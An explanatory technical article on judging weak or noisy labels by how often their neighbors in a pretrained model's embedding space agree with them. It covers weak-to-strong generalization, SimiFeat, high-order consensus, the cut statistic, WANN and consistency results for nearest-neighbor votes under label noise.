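# Judging weak labels by their neighbors in a strong model's embedding space

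## Weak labels, embeddings and the idea of asking the neighbors

Classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, mostly learn from labeled examples, and good labels are expensive. Many datasets therefore have weak labels, which come from an unreliable source such as a hurried annotator, a keyword-search rule, or a small, cheap model. This source is called the weak supervisor. Some of its labels are wrong, and nobody has the true labels (the ground truth) that would show which ones.

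One way to look for wrong labels that takes little work is to use a second, more capable model. A large pretrained model turns every input into a list of numbers, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. For any labeled example, we can find the examples that the large model places closest to it and count how many have the same label. If a review is labeled "unfavorable" and all its nearest neighbors are labeled "favorable", the label is suspect. The procedure needs no ground truth, but it does need the large model to place examples close together for reasons relevant to the label. The main uncertainty about the method is how heavily it depends on this.

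### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the problem a standard experimental form. The team, at OpenAI, was thinking about a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. The experiment runs in three steps. First, finetune a small pretrained model on true labels (that is, continue its training on the task) and let it label a fresh set of examples. Next, finetune a large pretrained model, the strong model, on those weak labels. Last, finetune another copy of the strong model on true labels, to learn how well it could have done. The three resulting accuracies give the performance gap recovered:

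performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Here the student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on true labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the value is 0.5. The value is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered half the gap. On reward modeling, where the task is to predict which of several chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of it.

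It is a little surprising that this works, since training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues explain it by assuming that the strong model already represents the task from its pretraining, so the weak labels only have to identify that representation, and roughly correct labels are enough. Checking labels by their neighbors relies on much the same assumption. If the strong model already separates favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, a review with the wrong label will stand out among its neighbors before any fine-tuning.

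The assumption holds only partly, at least for a simple version of "represents". The OpenAI team trained linear probes, classifiers that draw a single flat boundary through a model's internal numbers, on true labels. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, against 82% for finetuning the whole model. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their weak supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Success correlated with how far a model encoded concepts as straight directions in its activations. The checkpoint results fit the assumption well but can't prove it, because nearly everything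 about a language model improves during pretraining, and any two of those things will correlate.

Students also learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, the rate at which student and supervisor agreed was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the errors. This is a practical reason to sort the labels before training on them, and good sorting can improve accuracy a lot. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had a language model with 1 billion parameters label multiple-choice questions for a related model with 13 billion. Across five benchmarks, the larger model's average accuracy was 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on the weak labels that a filter rated most trustworthy, and 81.2% after training on true labels.

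Their filter is a small network that estimates from the weak model's activations whether its answer is correct. Training it requires labeled questions from a related benchmark. Neighbor checks don't need those labeled questions, and they use the strong model's embeddings instead. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applies the neighbor idea to weak-to-strong training by smoothing the weak labels over a graph of embeddings.

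### Embeddings, distances and agreement

An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent an input at a chosen layer, often several hundred or several thousand numbers long. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are two common measures of how close two embeddings a and b are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and does not depend on their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, because they point in the same direction. Rescaling every vector to length 1 makes the two measures rank neighbors identically, because the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

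The k nearest neighbors of an example are the k other examples whose embeddings are closest to its own. Neighborhood agreement is the share of those neighbors that have the same label as the example, possibly with more weight on the closer ones.

A rule might label ten kettle reviews, five favorable and five unfavorable, by marking as unfavorable any that contain "broke" or "leaks". It gets nine right but mislabels a favorable one that reads, "My old kettle broke. This one is wonderful." If the strong model's embeddings separate the two kinds of review well and k is 3, the mislabeled review's three nearest neighbors are all labeled "favorable". None share its label, so its agreement is 0 out of 3. The other favorable reviews may each have the mislabeled one among their neighbors, so they score at least 2 out of 3. The unfavorable reviews all score 3 out of 3. The mislabeled review therefore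 has the lowest agreement of the ten.

### Two assumptions

The kettle example came out right because it met two conditions. The true labels were alike among neighbors, and the labeling errors were not.

The first condition fails if the strong model arranges the reviews by something other than opinion. Reviews about delivery might be in one place and reviews about the lid in another, with happy and unhappy customers mixed in both. Agreement would then be around one half for both right and wrong labels. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022) define this condition as clusterability in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*. A dataset is clusterable to degree 1 − δ_k if an example and all its k nearest neighbors belong to the same true class with at least that probability. The value of δ_k is higher when some inputs have no single true class, such as a review with mixed opinions,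 or when the embeddings are poor for the task. It also grows with k, since each additional neighbor may belong to a different class.

This is a strict standard. If each of ten neighbors independently had a 0.9 probability of sharing the example's class, all ten would share it only about 35% of the time. Zhu and colleagues measured clusterability for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and found 64% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and only 20% on the related CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The method can still work when clusterability is low, because a vote among neighbors only needs the right class to get the most votes.

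The second condition concerns the errors. Zhu and colleagues assume that an example and its neighbors face the same chances of mislabeling, and that their labels then behave like k + 1 independent draws. Each neighbor counts as a fresh witness. Whether this is reasonable depends on where the errors come from, and the literature on label noise distinguishes three cases:

- Symmetric noise strikes every class with the same probability and sends the label to any of the other classes at random.
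- Asymmetric noise has probabilities that differ by class. Annotators may often label trucks as cars and hardly ever as frogs.
- Instance-dependent noise has probabilities that vary with the individual input, so that a blurred truck gets a wrong label more often than a sharp one.

Whether a vote among neighbors recovers the true class depends more on the error rate inside the neighborhood, and on which classes the wrong labels go to, than on the overall error rate. If symmetric noise corrupts 60% of the labels in a ten-class problem, the true class keeps 40% of the labels and each wrong class gets less than 7%, so the true class still wins the vote with enough neighbors. If the same 60% all went to one other class, that class would win every large vote.

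Instance-dependent noise is the worrying case because it allows shared errors, where the weak supervisor mislabels a whole group of similar examples and neighbors have the same wrong label. In the kettle example, four of the five favorable reviews might mention an old kettle that broke, and the rule would label all four "unfavorable". If these four lie closest to one another, each has three neighbors with the same wrong label and so gets a perfect agreement score. The fifth favorable review, the only one labeled correctly, would score 0 out of 3, so the check would flag it and miss the four errors.

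Errors by weak models are probably somewhere between independent slips and this. Burns and colleagues describe them as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. But they also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though training pushed all of them to imitate the supervisor. One reading is that the causes of a small model's mistakes are often not patterns that a large model represents compactly. The mistakes would then be scattered through the large model's embedding space, where neighbors with correct labels could expose them. This finding comes from finetuning, so it only hints at what the neighborhoods look like. It also offers little reassurance about keyword rules, since a language model easily represents a pattern like "contains the word broke".

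### Nearest neighbors before pretrained models

Judging a point by the labels around it is a much older idea than these models. In *Discriminatory Analysis*, a 1951 report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, Fix and Hodges asked how to decide which of two populations an observation comes from when we know almost nothing about the shape of either distribution. The usual methods assumed normal distributions. Fix and Hodges proposed choosing a number k, finding the k points nearest the new observation in the two samples combined, and comparing how many came from each. They proved that as the samples grow, with k growing too but more slowly, the decisions come to match those made with exact knowledge of both distributions. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that with unlimited data, a rule that uses only the single nearest neighbor errs at most twice as often as the best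 possible rule.

Both results use neighbors to classify new points. *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) introduced a rule that also uses neighbors to check the labeled points themselves. For each labeled sample, Wilson's editing rule finds the K nearest neighbors by Euclidean distance and deletes the sample if its class differs from the majority class among them. A new point then takes the class of its single nearest neighbor among the remaining samples.

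Wilson was thinking more of overlapping classes than of careless annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose there are two classes, 80% of the labels in some region are correct, errors are independent and K is 3. The majority of three neighbors is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.9. Editing therefore keeps about 90% of the correct labels and about 10% of the wrong ones, which reduces the share of errors from 20% to just under 3%. In one of Wilson's cases, two bell curves of width 1 centered at −2 and 2, editing with three neighbors brought the limiting error rate to within about 10% of the lowest possible.

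Those test problems had one measurement per sample, whereas photographs and paragraphs have many. Two pictures of the same truck in different light can differ at almost every pixel, and in spaces with very many dimensions raw distances tend to bunch together until "nearest" means little. Users of neighbor rules therefore needed a better distance, and one source was a network trained on the same dataset they were checking. The deep k-nearest-neighbor filter, an earlier method that Zhu and colleagues compare with their own, measures distances at the output layer of such a network. This is somewhat circular, because a network trained on wrong labels ends up memorizing some of them. It then places a truck mislabeled as a car among the cars, where the label looks correct.

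Pretrained embeddings avoid this circularity. BERT for text, CLIP for images and the various self-supervised models (which learn from the inputs alone) were trained without the labels in question, so errors in those labels cannot distort the distances. But the distances are not adapted to the task either. Someone who uses BERT to check the kettle reviews gets the notion of similarity that BERT's pretraining produced, which may or may not depend much on opinion.

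## How the agreement scores are computed

The methods in this section all start with an embedding and a weak label for every example. The fraction of an example's neighbors that share its label is a usable score, but a cutoff is still needed for when to suspect the label. Agreement from five of ten neighbors is poor if there are two equally common labels but good if there are a hundred. The methods differ mostly in how they deal with this problem.

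### SimiFeat's vote

Zhu and colleagues call their detector SimiFeat. It has a voting version and a ranking version. The voting version takes four steps:

1. Embed every example with a pretrained model.
2. Find each example's 10 nearest neighbors.
3. Count how often each class occurs among 11 labels, the neighbors' ten and the example's own, and divide by 11. The result is a vector of label frequencies with one entry per class. Closer neighbors can get more weight.
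4. Flag the example if its own label is not the most frequent one.

Suppose a kettle review labeled "unfavorable" has seven neighbors labeled "favorable" and three labeled "unfavorable". With its own label included, the frequencies are 7/11 and 4/11, so the vote flags it. If the neighbors had split five to five, the review's own label would have broken the tie, and the review would have passed. With more classes, a label can pass with far fewer matching neighbors. A photo labeled "truck" passes with only three trucks among its ten neighbors if the others are three cars, two ships and two planes.

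The procedure then runs 21 times on randomly altered copies of the data. For photos, these are standard alterations such as cropping or mirroring. Each run gives slightly different embeddings and therefore slightly different neighbors, and the method flags an example if at least 11 of the 21 runs flagged it. This reduces the effect of chance in borderline cases, where a single neighbor could change the vote. It doesn't help when the embeddings sort the examples by the wrong property, since all 21 runs have that fault.

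The vote uses no true labels, but the choice of k, the number of neighbors, indirectly relied on them. Zhu and colleagues chose k = 10 after plotting, for several pretrained models, how quickly neighborhoods on CIFAR-10 stop being pure as k grows. This plot requires the true classes. They kept k = 10 for their other CIFAR experiments without further tuning.

### SimiFeat's ranking

A vote treats a label that wins by 11 to 0 and one that wins by 6 to 5 as equally sound. The ranking version of SimiFeat gives each example a score instead, the cosine similarity between its frequency vector and a vector with a 1 for the given label and 0 everywhere else. This simplifies to

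score = frequency of the given label / length of the frequency vector

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared frequencies. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the score with three examples that all truly belong to class 1:

| Example | Label frequencies | Given label | Raw frequency of given label | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 (right) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
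| B | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 (right) | 0.34 | 0.59 |

C has the lowest raw frequency, so removing only the lowest-scoring label would remove a correct one. The cosine score correctly ranks B lowest because it divides each label's frequency by the length of the frequency vector. That length is 0.72 for A and B, whose neighbors concentrate on two classes, and only 0.58 for C, whose neighbors are spread over three. C's label has little support, but no other class has more. B's label has somewhat more support than C's, but another class has more support than B's label.

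The margin between B and C is thin, and it's easy to find cases that the score ranks wrongly. An example labeled 1 with frequencies 0.48, 0.52 and 0 scores 0.68, well above C, even though its label loses the vote. With two classes, the division doesn't change the order, because the cosine score rises whenever the raw frequency does. SimiFeat therefore ranks the kettle reviews by their share of agreeing labels.

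SimiFeat also ranks the examples with each given label separately, so it would never rank B, which is labeled 2, against A and C. But the same problem arises within one label, because an example labeled 1 with frequencies 0.4, 0.6 and 0 has the same two scores as B.

What remains is to decide how many examples to flag at the bottom of each list. SimiFeat flags as many as it expects to be wrong. If N examples have the label j, this number is

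N × (1 − P(true class j, given label j))

and Bayes' rule supplies the probability:

P(true class j, given label j) = P(label j, given true class j) × P(true class j) / P(label j)

The denominator is the share of examples labeled j. The two quantities in the numerator depend on the true classes, which are unknown, so SimiFeat estimates both quantities from the weak labels.

### Noise rates from pairs and triples of neighbors

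The estimate uses high-order consensus (HOC), a method from *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021). If two neighbors have the same true class but different labels, at least one label must be wrong. The frequency of these disagreements therefore provides information about the error rate, even though no single disagreement shows which label is wrong.

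With two classes the calculation fits on half a page. Let p be the share of reviews that are truly favorable, a the probability that a favorable review gets the label "favorable", and b the probability that an unfavorable review gets it by mistake. These are three unknowns, so three measurements are necessary. Let m₁ be the share of reviews labeled "favorable", m₂ the share of reviews for which both the review and its nearest neighbor have that label, and m₃ the share for which the review and its two nearest neighbors all have it. Then

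m₁ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

m₂ = p·a² + (1 − p)·b²

m₃ = p·a³ + (1 − p)·b³

The squares and cubes come from the two assumptions in the previous section. Neighbors have the same true class, so the same a or b applies to all of them, and their errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

Suppose the measurements are 0.62, 0.502 and 0.4406. Some algebra shows that a and b are the two solutions of x² − s·x + q = 0, with

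s = (m₃ − m₁·m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 1.1 and q = s·m₁ − m₂ = 0.18

The solutions are 0.9 and 0.2, and the first equation then gives p = 0.6. So 10% of the favorable reviews and 20% of the unfavorable ones have the wrong label. Out of 1,000 reviews, 620 are labeled "favorable", and 540 of those labels are correct. SimiFeat would flag the 80 lowest-scoring reviews in that group and, by the same arithmetic, the 60 lowest-scoring of the 380 labeled "unfavorable".

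The equations don't determine which solution is a and which is b. They hold equally well with a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and p = 0.4, but then most labels would be wrong. HOC rules this out by assuming that the most likely label for each class is the correct one. The method looks at two neighbors instead of one because pairs give only two equations, for m₁ and m₂, and there are three unknowns.

With more classes, the unknowns become a noise transition matrix, a table with one probability for each combination of true class and given label. Ten classes give 1,110 equations. HOC solves them approximately by repeatedly adjusting the matrix and the class shares to bring the predicted frequencies as close as possible to the measured ones. It measures the frequencies on random samples of examples because overlapping triples are not independent. For image datasets with one overall matrix, the 2021 study used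 50 rounds of 15,000 examples. HOC can also run separately in different regions of the embedding space to allow for varying error rates. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues estimated 300 local matrices, each from a neighborhood of 250 examples.

An advantage of HOC is that it only requires an example and its two nearest neighbors to share a true class. If each neighbor has a 0.9 probability of sharing the example's class, as in the earlier example, both neighbors share it 81% of the time, while all ten share it only 35% of the time. Real embeddings don't always meet this requirement. In one test, using embeddings from networks trained with 40% of the labels wrong, about 80% of CIFAR-10 examples and 68% of CIFAR-100 examples shared a true class with both neighbors.

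The denominator in the formula for s, m₂ − m₁², measures how much more often neighbors share the label than they would by chance. If the strong model's embeddings don't group reviews by opinion, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero, and the result is close to meaningless. With mediocre embeddings, some neighbors differ in true class. HOC counts the resulting label disagreements as errors, so its estimated noise rate tends to be too high. Errors that neighbors share lower the estimate. If neighbors always repeated one another's mistakes, m₁, m₂ and m₃ would be equal and the solutions would be 1 and 0, so HOC would estimate that there are no errors and SimiFeat's ranking would flag nothing.

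On CIFAR-10 photos labeled by paid annotators, whose errors were presumably not fully independent, the estimated probabilities were still fairly accurate, differing from the true ones by a total of about 0.1 per class. *Beyond Images* (2022) adapts the approach to tasks with lower-quality features.

### The cut statistic

If 90% of all reviews are labeled "favorable", about 90% of a favorable review's neighbors will have the same label even when the embeddings are pure noise. The cut statistic corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance.

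Judging labels by their neighbors predates pretrained embeddings. Zighed et al. (2002) test a whole dataset by linking examples that are close together, counting the links that must be cut to separate the classes, and comparing that count with its distribution under random labels. If the labels need about as many cuts as random ones would, neighbors provide no information about class. Later work applied the same comparison to single examples to find wrong labels.

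Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, combined the per-example version with embeddings from BERT and similar models, mostly for text that keyword rules had labeled. They link two examples if either is among the other's 20 nearest neighbors. Each link gets the weight w = 1 / (1 + distance), so closer neighbors count more, and a link is "cut" if its two ends have different labels. Let π be the base rate of an example's label, meaning its share of all labels in the dataset. Four quantities follow:

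J = sum of the weights of the example's cut links

μ = (1 − π) × sum of the weights of all its links

σ² = π(1 − π) × sum of the squared weights of all its links

Z = (J − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance that J would have if every neighbor's label were drawn at random from the dataset's overall mix of labels. Z is the number of standard deviations by which the disagreement exceeds chance. A strongly negative Z means the neighbors agree much more often than they would by chance, so low values are good.

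With 20 equally weighted neighbors, the weights cancel out and can be set to 1. If the label's base rate is 0.5 and 4 neighbors disagree, then μ = 10, σ² = 5 and Z = (4 − 10) / 2.24, or about −2.7, which is decent evidence for the label. If the base rate is 0.9 and 2 neighbors disagree, agreement is higher, at 90%, but μ = 2 and Z = 0. This agreement is no evidence for the label, because random labels would agree just as often.

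The correction has a drawback when one label is rare. Suppose 90% of reviews are labeled "favorable" and 10% "unfavorable". A favorable review whose 20 neighbors all agree has J = 0, μ = 2 and Z = −1.5. An unfavorable review with 4 neighbors that agree and 16 that disagree has J = 16, μ = 18 and the same Z. Both have two more agreeing neighbors than chance predicts, so their labels are scored as equally trustworthy, even though a vote among the neighbors would flag the second. Z measures how surprising the agreement would be if labels were random, not how likely the label is to be right.

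For this reason, a single ranking by Z tends to favor rare labels. Lang and colleagues note that the selected examples can be unbalanced and that separate rankings for each label would prevent this if the true class shares were known. They used one overall ranking for simplicity.

The published code probably adds to the imbalance by counting each example among its own 20 neighbors, at distance 0 and therefore with weight 1. Its label always matches itself, and if the other 19 neighbors are at distance 9, each has a weight of 0.1, so the example counts as much as ten of them. With these weights, an example whose other neighbors agree exactly as often as chance predicts gets a Z of about −2.8 if its label has a base rate of 10%, and about −0.3 if the base rate is 90%. Removing the example from its own neighborhood would fix this.

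Lang and colleagues train only on the fraction β of examples with the lowest Z. They did not tune the number of neighbors. On one question-sorting dataset, changing it from 5 to 80 moved the trained classifier's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

### WANN's reliability score

SimiFeat and the cut statistic fix the size of the neighborhood in advance, whereas WANN (Weighted Adaptive Nearest Neighbor) derives its score from the size. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich et al., 2024) introduced WANN for images, using embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million images without labels.

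For each training example, WANN takes a majority vote among the 11 nearest neighbors. Unlike in SimiFeat, the example's own label does not take part. If the winner matches the example's label, the search stops. Otherwise WANN tries 13 neighbors, then 15, and so on up to 51. The reliability score is 1 divided by the first size that works. A label that 11 neighbors confirm scores 1/11, or 0.091, and a label that no size confirms scores 1/51, or 0.020. The lower limit of 11 comes from SimiFeat, since Zhu and colleagues had found 10 neighbors suitable for detecting errors. (Anyone who implements the method from the printed pseudocode should add the stop. Without it, the loop overwrites each success and stores the largest size that works instead of the smallest.)

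The score is coarse, with only 21 possible values. A label gets the same value whether 6 or all 11 of its 11 neighbors agree with it. A label that has only a narrow majority among 51 neighbors gets the same lowest value as one that has no majority. Photos that share a wrong label, as in the kettle example, can also get the top score. Seven such photos are enough if they lie closest to one another, because each then has the other six among its 11 neighbors, which is a majority.

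WANN mainly uses the scores to classify new images. It finds the training example nearest to the new image and uses the neighborhood size at which that example's label was confirmed, so a score of 1/15 means that 15 neighbors vote. The reasoning is that a suspicious label nearby calls for a larger sample, while a reliable one allows a smaller, more specific neighborhood. Each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's own score. The weighting is mild because the highest score is only about 4.6 times the lowest, so five of the least reliable labels outweigh one of the most reliable.

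WANN discards no labels, so it needs no cutoff. For a side task, however, Di Salvo and colleagues drop every example with the minimum score of 1/51 before compressing the embeddings with a technique that depends on correct labels.

### Cost

All of these scores can be computed without training a network on the weak labels. The strong model processes each example once, or 21 times with SimiFeat's altered copies, and then a program finds the neighbors.

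Exact search compares every example with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, reaching a trillion for a million examples. The largest text dataset that Lang and colleagues used has 96,000 training examples, which makes 9.2 billion distances. Their sample code holds all of them in memory at once, about 37 gigabytes at four bytes each. A program can instead process the data in blocks and keep only the 20 smallest distances per example, which takes much less memory but just as many comparisons.

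Approximate search avoids most of the comparisons by organizing the embeddings in advance. For example, it can link each embedding to a few nearby ones, then follow those links toward the closest matches. It sometimes misses a true neighbor, but Di Salvo and colleagues expect the effect on accuracy to be negligible because distance is only a rough guide to similarity. This seems plausible for scores that average over 10 or 20 neighbors, but less so for HOC, which uses only two.

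Earlier versions of the cut statistic were far slower. *Edge Weight Filter*, an implementation in the programming language R, links two examples only if no third example is closer to both of them than they are to each other. Checking every pair takes so long that the documentation's demonstration, which uses data on just 60 flowers, is switched off.

### Flags, rankings and where to cut

SimiFeat's vote either flags an example or doesn't, while the cosine score and Z rank the examples. A ranking is more useful when a person will recheck the labels, because they can start with the worst-scoring examples and stop when time runs out. Automatic filtering requires a cutoff, and a good cutoff depends on how many labels are wrong.

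When fewer labels are wrong, a larger share of a detector's flags are mistakes, even if it catches wrong labels and flags correct ones at the same rates. In *Comparison of two topological approaches for dealing with noisy labeling*, by Rico, Muhlenbach and colleagues (2015), the detectors, one of them based on the cut statistic, found almost 90% of the wrong labels while flagging less than 20% of the correct ones. Suppose the rates are exactly 90% and 20%. If 400 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the detector flags 360 wrong labels and 120 correct ones, so three quarters of its flags are right. If only 100 are wrong, it flags 90 wrong labels and 180 correct ones, so two thirds of its flags are mistakes.

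*Edge Weight Filter* uses a significance test to turn the cut statistic into flags. It flags an example unless its neighbors disagree with its label clearly less often than chance predicts. The code passes the mean to the normal distribution where the standard deviation belongs, which appears to be a bug. For an example with 20 equally weighted neighbors and a base rate of one half, the default threshold should accept up to 8 disagreeing neighbors, but the code accepts only up to 3.

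SimiFeat's ranking sets its cutoff from HOC's estimated noise rates, so it needs no true labels, but errors in those estimates shift the cutoff. If HOC estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong when only 10% are, at least half of the flags will be mistakes even if the ranking is perfect. The vote doesn't depend on HOC because it makes each decision from one neighborhood alone. Zhu and colleagues warn that the vote is less robust when embeddings are poor and the true class leads the others by only a small margin.

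The cut statistic computes Z without noise rates or true labels, but Lang and colleagues used validation examples with true labels to choose β. They tried ten values from 0.1 to 1.0, trained a classifier with each, and kept the value whose classifier did best on those examples. Their text datasets came with between 200 and 12,000 of them. Someone without any could fix β in advance. The best constant value across their experiments was 0.6, though they needed true labels to find it.

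## What is proved when label errors are random

If label errors are independent, we can calculate exactly how much evidence a neighborhood's agreement provides. Most theorems about nearest neighbors and noisy labels extend this calculation to mixed-class neighborhoods and varying error rates. Errors that neighbors share need a separate theory.

### Eleven neighbors

Take two equally common classes, and suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others. An example has 11 neighbors that all truly belong to the same class. The majority of their labels is right if at most 5 are wrong. The probability that exactly j are wrong is C(11, j) × 0.3^j × 0.7^(11−j), where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j neighbors out of 11. Adding the cases from j = 0 to j = 5 gives

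0.020 + 0.093 + 0.200 + 0.257 + 0.220 + 0.132 = 0.922

When each label is right 70% of the time, the majority label among 11 neighbors is right 92% of the time. This gain shrinks quickly as the error rate approaches one half. When 45% of labels are wrong, the majority among 11 neighbors is right only 63% of the time, and reaching 92% takes about 200 neighbors.

Judging a particular label is a slightly different calculation. Suppose a review is labeled "favorable", 8 of its 11 neighbors have the same label, and all 12 reviews truly belong to one class. If that class is "favorable", 9 labels are right (the review's own and the 8 that agree) and 3 are wrong. This pattern has probability 0.7⁹ × 0.3³. If the class is "unfavorable", 9 labels are wrong and 3 are right, with probability 0.3⁹ × 0.7³. The classes are equally common, so the odds that the label is right are the ratio of the two probabilities:

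(0.7⁹ × 0.3³) / (0.3⁹ × 0.7³) = (7/3)⁶ ≈ 161 to 1

If the error rate is τ, and A neighbors agree with an example's label while D disagree, the odds that the label is correct are ((1 − τ)/τ)^(A − D + 1). The extra 1 is the example's own label. Only the difference between A and D matters, so agreement from 53 of 101 neighbors (52%) is as strong as agreement from 8 of 11 (73%). If 5 of 11 agree, the odds are even. If 4 of 11 agree and τ = 0.3, the odds are about 5 to 1 against the label.

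When the classes are not equally common, the ratio of their shares also multiplies the odds. Suppose only 10% of reviews are truly unfavorable. At a 30% error rate, about four in five "unfavorable" labels are wrong, because mislabeled favorable reviews outnumber correctly labeled unfavorable ones by 27 to 7. If 8 of 11 neighbors agree with such a label, it is still 18 times as likely to be right as wrong.

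### What random errors do to the vote

Real neighborhoods can contain both classes. The standard way to describe the mix is a function η(x), the probability that an example with embedding x truly belongs to the positive class, here "favorable". No rule based on x alone has a lower error rate than answering "favorable" exactly when η(x) is above one half. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and its answer is the Bayes-optimal label. A method is consistent if its error rate approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the amount of data grows.

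The value of η depends on the embedding. If the strong model's embedding does not capture opinion, η is close to one half everywhere, and a vote among neighbors could be consistent and still useless. The theorems compare the vote with the best possible use of the given embedding, but they do not establish how good that best use is.

Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, analyzed what happens when a favorable example gets the wrong label with probability τ₊ and an unfavorable one with probability τ₋. Favorable examples keep their label with probability 1 − τ₊, and unfavorable ones get the label "favorable" with probability τ₋. The probability of seeing the label "favorable" at x is therefore

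η̃(x) = (1 − τ₊ − τ₋) η(x) + τ₋

With enough data, the share of "favorable" labels around x approaches η̃(x), so the vote depends on whether η̃(x) is above one half.

For symmetric noise, where both error rates equal τ, the formula simplifies to η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2τ)(η − ½). As long as τ is below one half, the noise pulls every neighborhood toward an even split but never past it. At 30% noise, a neighborhood that is 90% favorable has 66% "favorable" labels, which is still a majority. Gao and colleagues proved that the k-nearest-neighbor vote converges at the same rate as without noise, but their error bound gains a term, 2τ / ((1 − 2τ)√k), which equals 1.5/√k at 30% noise and shrinks only as k grows.

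Symmetric noise is mild for other classifiers too. If a classifier's true error rate is R and the noise rate is τ, its measured error rate on the noisy labels is τ + (1 − 2τ)R. At 30% noise, classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 20% have measured rates of 34% and 38%, so the better one still scores better. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data works under random noise because the noise preserves this order. But the noise also shrinks the gap, so detecting it takes more data.

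Gao and colleagues proved that copying the nearest neighbor's label is inconsistent under random noise. In a pure neighborhood with 30% noise, the copied label is wrong 30% of the time however large the dataset, because more data bring the neighbor closer without making its label more reliable. Any fixed k has the same problem, though less severely. At the same noise rate, the majority of SimiFeat's 11 labels is wrong in 8% of pure neighborhoods. For the vote to be consistent, k has to grow with the dataset, as in Fix and Hodges's proof.

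### Errors that favor one class

Suppose an annotator randomly mislabels 40% of favorable reviews as "unfavorable" but labels every unfavorable review correctly, so τ₊ = 0.4 and τ₋ = 0. In a neighborhood where 60% of reviews are truly favorable, the share labeled "favorable" is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The majority vote is therefore "unfavorable", which is wrong. More data doesn't correct the error, because it only brings the observed share closer to 36%.

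With these rates, the noise changes the result of the vote wherever η is between 0.5 and 0.83. Gao and colleagues describe the affected examples as a handful, but the number depends on how many examples have η in this range. Where η is 0 or 1, the noise doesn't change the result as long as both error rates are below one half. Asymmetric noise is therefore nearly harmless when the strong model separates the classes cleanly, but affects many examples when the model mixes them.

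Their remedy, Robust k-Nearest Neighbor (RkNN), moves the threshold. Putting η = ½ into the formula gives the new threshold, η̃ = ½(1 + τ₋ − τ₊), which is 0.3 for this annotator. Since favorable reviews are mislabeled more often, only a vote for "unfavorable" can be caused by the noise. RkNN therefore changes the answer to "favorable" where the share of "favorable" labels is between 0.3 and 0.5, and keeps all other answers. This corrects the answer for the neighborhood with a share of 0.36. Gao and colleagues proved that this one-sided correction is consistent if the error rates are known.

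The noise rates usually aren't known, but *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (Reeve and Kabán, 2019) shows that RkNN can also work with rates estimated from the weak labels. If some region contains only unfavorable reviews, the share of "favorable" labels there is τ₋, and no region has a lower share. Likewise, if some region contains only favorable reviews, the share there is 1 − τ₊, and no region has a higher share. The algorithm therefore computes the share around every example and uses the minimum to estimate τ₋ and the maximum to estimate 1 − τ₊. With these estimates, RkNN converges as fast as the best possible method with noise-free labels, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof requires τ₊ + τ₋ to be less than 1, η to get arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 somewhere in the data, and η to change smoothly. The rate is faster if few examples have an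 η near one half.

Reeve and Kabán also proved that the uncorrected vote can fail. In one example, η is 0.583 for a third of all inputs, τ₊ is 0.3 and τ₋ is 0.1. The share of "favorable" labels there is 0.6 × 0.583 + 0.1 = 0.45, so even with unlimited data an ordinary vote picks the less likely true label for the whole third, which adds 5.6 percentage points to the error rate. RkNN would pick the more likely label there because its threshold would be 0.4.

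However, minimums and maximums are unreliable at the neighborhood sizes people use in practice. With k = 10 and τ₊ = 0.3, about 3% of purely favorable neighborhoods contain ten "favorable" labels by chance. In a dataset with thousands of reviews, at least one neighborhood will almost certainly be unanimous, so the estimate of τ₊ will be 0. Reeve and Kabán's bound is also weak for small neighborhoods. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the part of the bound that accounts for chance is 0.84 at k = 10, which is too large to be useful for a probability, and 0.08 at k = 1,000.

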